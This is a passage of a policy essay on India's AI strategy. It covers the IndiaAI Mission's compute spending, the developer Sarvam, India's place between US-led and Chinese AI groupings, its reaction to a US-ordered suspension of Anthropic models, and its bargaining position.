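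Holding out eventually let India have both nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear trade, a combination the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only to the five recognised nuclear powers. But India waited 34 years for the trade, and nuclear power still supplies only about 3% of its electricity.

Pakistan's experience suggests that refusal alone would not have been enough. Pakistan also rejected the treaty, tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and asked Washington for a similar exemption, but Washington said no. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, while India had a much better record on exports. India was also a bigger market and a possible counterweight to China. India's own scientists and reactors, along with alternative suppliers, let it survive the wait, but it won the exemption because the United States had come to want something from it.

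Waiting would do far more harm in AI than in nuclear weapons, because AI capacity goes out of date much faster than a bomb design. If the leader's effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will increase a thousandfold while another country stands still for three years.

Supercomputers are a closer comparison to AI. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India the Cray machine it wanted and offered a weaker one. India started its own programme in 1988 and finished a supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. That was quick, but the machine used British processors. India's AI programme also depends on foreign chips.

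### What the IndiaAI Mission has bought

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. That is about 0.006% of GDP a year, a little over half the share that Canada spends on its compute programme. The Mission subsidises processors that private companies own and rent out. Start-ups and researchers rent them for about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). Most of the results below come from *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026).

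| Item | Result by August 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | More than 38,000 | 1.3% of the number in Leicht's plan for a joint frontier model |
| Computing time approved for 237 projects | 9.3 million processor-hours | About ten days' work for 38,000 processors |
| Models | 20 proposals chosen for support | 8 of them are small language models |
| Applications | 62 prototypes | 20 are in use |

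The table probably leaves out computing time allotted to the main model developers. In 2025 the government allotted one of them, the Bengaluru company Sarvam, 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million processor-hours.

The Indian developer Sarvam built a model in 2025 on top of one from France's Mistral, then trained its own from scratch. In February 2026 it released open models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026) reported in late August that Sarvam planned a trillion-parameter model within six months, so it should appear by the end of February 2027. China's Moonshot published a model of that size in July 2025. Size is a poor measure of quality, but Sarvam would need excellent results to be no more than a year behind the Chinese open models. Another Indian developer, Krutrim, has given up building foundation models and now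 sells cloud services.

The Indian government plans to take a stake in the AI startup Sarvam in exchange for subsidised computing. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* puts the stake at 1–2%, which would be worth $15–30 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. By comparison, South Korea is investing about $3.5 billion in its frontier project.

In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the companies supplying the Mission's processors would probably also sell capacity to foreign customers. This is surprising because India is short of compute. Either foreign customers pay more, or Indian developers cannot yet use all the available capacity.

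American companies have promised far more. In late 2025 Google pledged $15 billion over five years for an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion by 2029. Together, these two pledges are 26 times the Mission's whole budget. Amazon pledged another $35 billion by 2030, though this covers all its Indian businesses. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax exemption until 2047 on services they sell to the world from Indian data centres. India will get buildings, jobs and faster service, but its largest AI sites will belong to companies subject to American law.

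### Delhi, San Francisco and Shanghai

India used the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 to present itself as a host open to all countries. The summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), now has the support of 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris, but could easily accept this one because the text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. One project it mentions, a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, is meant to widen access to basic AI resources but does not oblige anyone to provide them.

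India joined Pax Silica at the same summit, on 20 February. In November it went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) explains that the declaration covers infrastructure such as power, ports and communications, as well as technologies whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. But Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that it neither names China nor bans any supplier, and promises India no investment, contracts or automatic access to controlled technology.

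India did not join WAICO, whose founders include Russia and India's rival Pakistan. The government does not seem to have explained why. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over international AI rules. India distrusts China, and after a border clash killed 20 Indian soldiers in 2020, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. But it does not reject all Chinese AI. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers, where the Chinese company could not see the data.

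At the BRICS summit in Delhi in September, India made a friendly gesture toward China. The leaders' declaration acknowledged the contribution of the Shanghai AI conference where China had launched WAICO, according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). President Xi promoted a BRICS community for open-source AI, while Prime Minister Modi warned against using technology and minerals as weapons, which could apply to American models as well as Chinese rare earths. The Hindu newspaper saw India taking a middle path, according to a summary in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*. India was also wary of a permanent BRICS payment system that might strengthen China's currency, according to the same platform's *Does the BRICS Summit Signify a Shift for Indian Foreign Policy?*

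### After the June cut-off

When Washington's order led Anthropic to suspend two models, more users stood to lose access in India than in any other foreign country. India accounts for 5.8% of use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, second only to the United States, according to The Wire. The day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest software exporter, announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude.

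The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes a loud reaction from investors and founders. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller open models, including Chinese ones, that no American order could switch off. The venture investor Hemant Mohapatra argued that talent and access to compute matter more than capital.

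Officials mostly sought reassurance. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, raised the matter at the Pax Silica summit in Washington in late June. He told the South China Morning Post that American officials had given what he considered an assurance that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). In ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he more cautiously described an American intention to ensure that access would not be a problem "for trusted partners". This is much weaker, because Washington decides who is a trusted partner. The day after he spoke, Washington began restoring Mythos 5, but only to American organisations.

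India showed some signs of a new policy at home. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* cites a single unnamed source for the claim that the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. In July, Vaishnaw promised more computing capacity (Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026)). The same month, the government dismissed as fake a report that it had told ministries not to deploy OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity models (webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026)).

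The largest commitment was a new chip programme of 1.27 trillion rupees, reported in Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is twelve times the Mission's budget, but ministers had announced the programme months before the order. Unlike South Korea, India did not fund a frontier project. The cut-off seems to have changed the debate in India much more than it changed policy.

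### Three readings

Those who think India is bandwagoning with the United States point out that it joined the American group soon after a tariff deal, and then signed a stricter declaration that several US treaty allies did not sign. It has also invited American companies to build its largest data centres. On this view, talk of autonomy makes aligning with the United States easier to defend at home.

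Former foreign secretary Nirupama Rao describes something closer to traditional hedging. She says in *China will push for a 'Greater BRICS'* (2026) that India's aim in BRICS is "reform without rupture". India wants more influence for the Global South and protection from economic coercion, without losing access to Western markets, capital and technology. BRICS is useful to India because it is non-Western, but it would be much less useful if it turned against the West.

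Supporters of self-reliance think India needs American chips and models only temporarily. They argue that it can use them to train engineers, adapt AI to its own languages and build a chip industry. Vaishnaw hopes the country can be self-sufficient in chips in about six years.

| What India did | Bandwagoning | Hedging | Buying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration | Explains it well | Partly explains it | Explains it if chips follow |
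| Stayed out of WAICO | Explains it well | Does not explain it | Says little about it |
| Hosted BRICS and praised the Shanghai conference | Does not explain it | Explains it well | Says little about it |
| Kept using American models after June | Explains it well | Explains it if India has a fall-back | Explains it well |
| Spends 0.006% of GDP a year on the AI Mission | Explains it well | Partly explains it | Does not explain it |
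| Launched a large chip programme | Does not explain it | Explains it well | Explains it well |

Rao's reading best describes India's diplomacy as a whole, but it fits AI less well because India has no Chinese AI partner to match its American ones. Its fallback is some subsidised processors, Sarvam and the open models it can download. Like Japan, India has mostly sided with the United States because China is the nearer threat, while keeping some domestic capacity in reserve.

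The evidence is weakest that India is buying time. A country that expected to need its own frontier AI soon would be spending more than this. Sahdev's argument partly justifies the low spending, since he thinks India should spend less on computing, which gets cheaper every year, and more on collecting data in its many languages. That makes sense for translation or farm advice, where the task changes little over time. But it does not help India catch up with a leader that benefits from the same falling prices, and India cannot benefit from cheaper chips if Washington refuses to license their export.

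### What India can bargain with

India has a huge number of users, but they bring in little revenue. OpenAI charges less than $5 a month there, according to 凤凰网. If 50 million Indians paid $5 a month, the total would be $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of what the five largest American spenders expect to invest in 2026. Companies still want those users for future growth and for what they learn from them, so India could probably win local data centres or lower prices. Getting Washington to give up an export control in exchange for access to those users would be harder.

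Indian engineers are important to American technology companies, but India's government cannot easily withhold them, because they choose where to work and many of the best leave the country. The United States can restrict their entry, as it did in September 2025 with a $100,000 fee on new applications for the skilled-worker visas that mostly go to Indians. AI may also reduce demand for these engineers. In June the American property company Opendoor closed its Indian office, which had about 250 employees, and its chief executive cited teams built around AI as a reason.

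India has a better claim to unusual data. It has 22 official languages and hundreds of others, and its public services create enormous numbers of records. But American companies already collect some of this data from their Indian users. To gain leverage, the government would have to gather data those companies cannot get and set conditions on its use that don't make access too hard for Indian developers.

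India's strongest asset is its position against China, as it was in 2008. Washington wants a large Asian partner that can make electronics and will not pass technology to Beijing. This did not protect India from the 50% tariff, and like other countries' leverage, it would shrink under AI dominance. The 2008 exemption is a somewhat misleading precedent because the United States, though the only superpower at the time, was preparing for a stronger China.

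Chips are India's clearest weakness. The new programme aims to meet 75% of domestic demand by 2030, according to IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026), and the government has approved ten plants. Most will package chips or make older types for cars, phones and appliances, so India could reach its target and still import every advanced AI processor.

India generates more than 200 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a campus as large as the one planned in Abu Dhabi would use only about 2% of it. Supplying steady power in particular places is harder, especially at night, when solar panels produce nothing and coal plants have to generate most of the electricity.

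Low research spending may hold India back for longer. India spends about 0.6% of GDP on research and development, compared with more than 2.5% in China and about 5% in South Korea. India could wait decades with its nuclear programme because it had trained its own scientists and kept paying them, but many of the Indians who know how to train a frontier AI model work in California.

### Decisions that would show its choice

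An offer with exclusive terms would be the clearest test of whether India is bandwagoning or hedging. Washington might offer guaranteed chips and models if India promised to keep Chinese open models out of public services, or never to join WAICO. Accepting would suggest that India is bandwagoning, particularly if it got no written protection against another cut-off. If India refused but stayed in Pax Silica, or joined WAICO as well, it would look much more like a hedger. At the next BRICS summit, in China in 2027, Modi will have to decide whether Indian developers join Xi's open-source community.

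A budget would be better evidence of India's plans than a summit. Pai's fund would cost about 0.14% of GDP a year, which is 24 times the Mission's average annual spending and, as a share of GDP, not far below South Korea's frontier project. If the government approved something on that scale and ordered the processors, the case for buying time would become strong. Renaming the Mission and giving it slightly more money would leave India about as dependent as it is now.

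India will face smaller choices sooner. If Sarvam delivers its trillion-parameter model on time, ministries can use it for public services or keep buying American models. The companies that supply the IndiaAI Mission's processors may also have to choose between Indian developers and foreign customers who pay more. A government serious about building its own models would reserve enough of those processors for that work before the next shortage.
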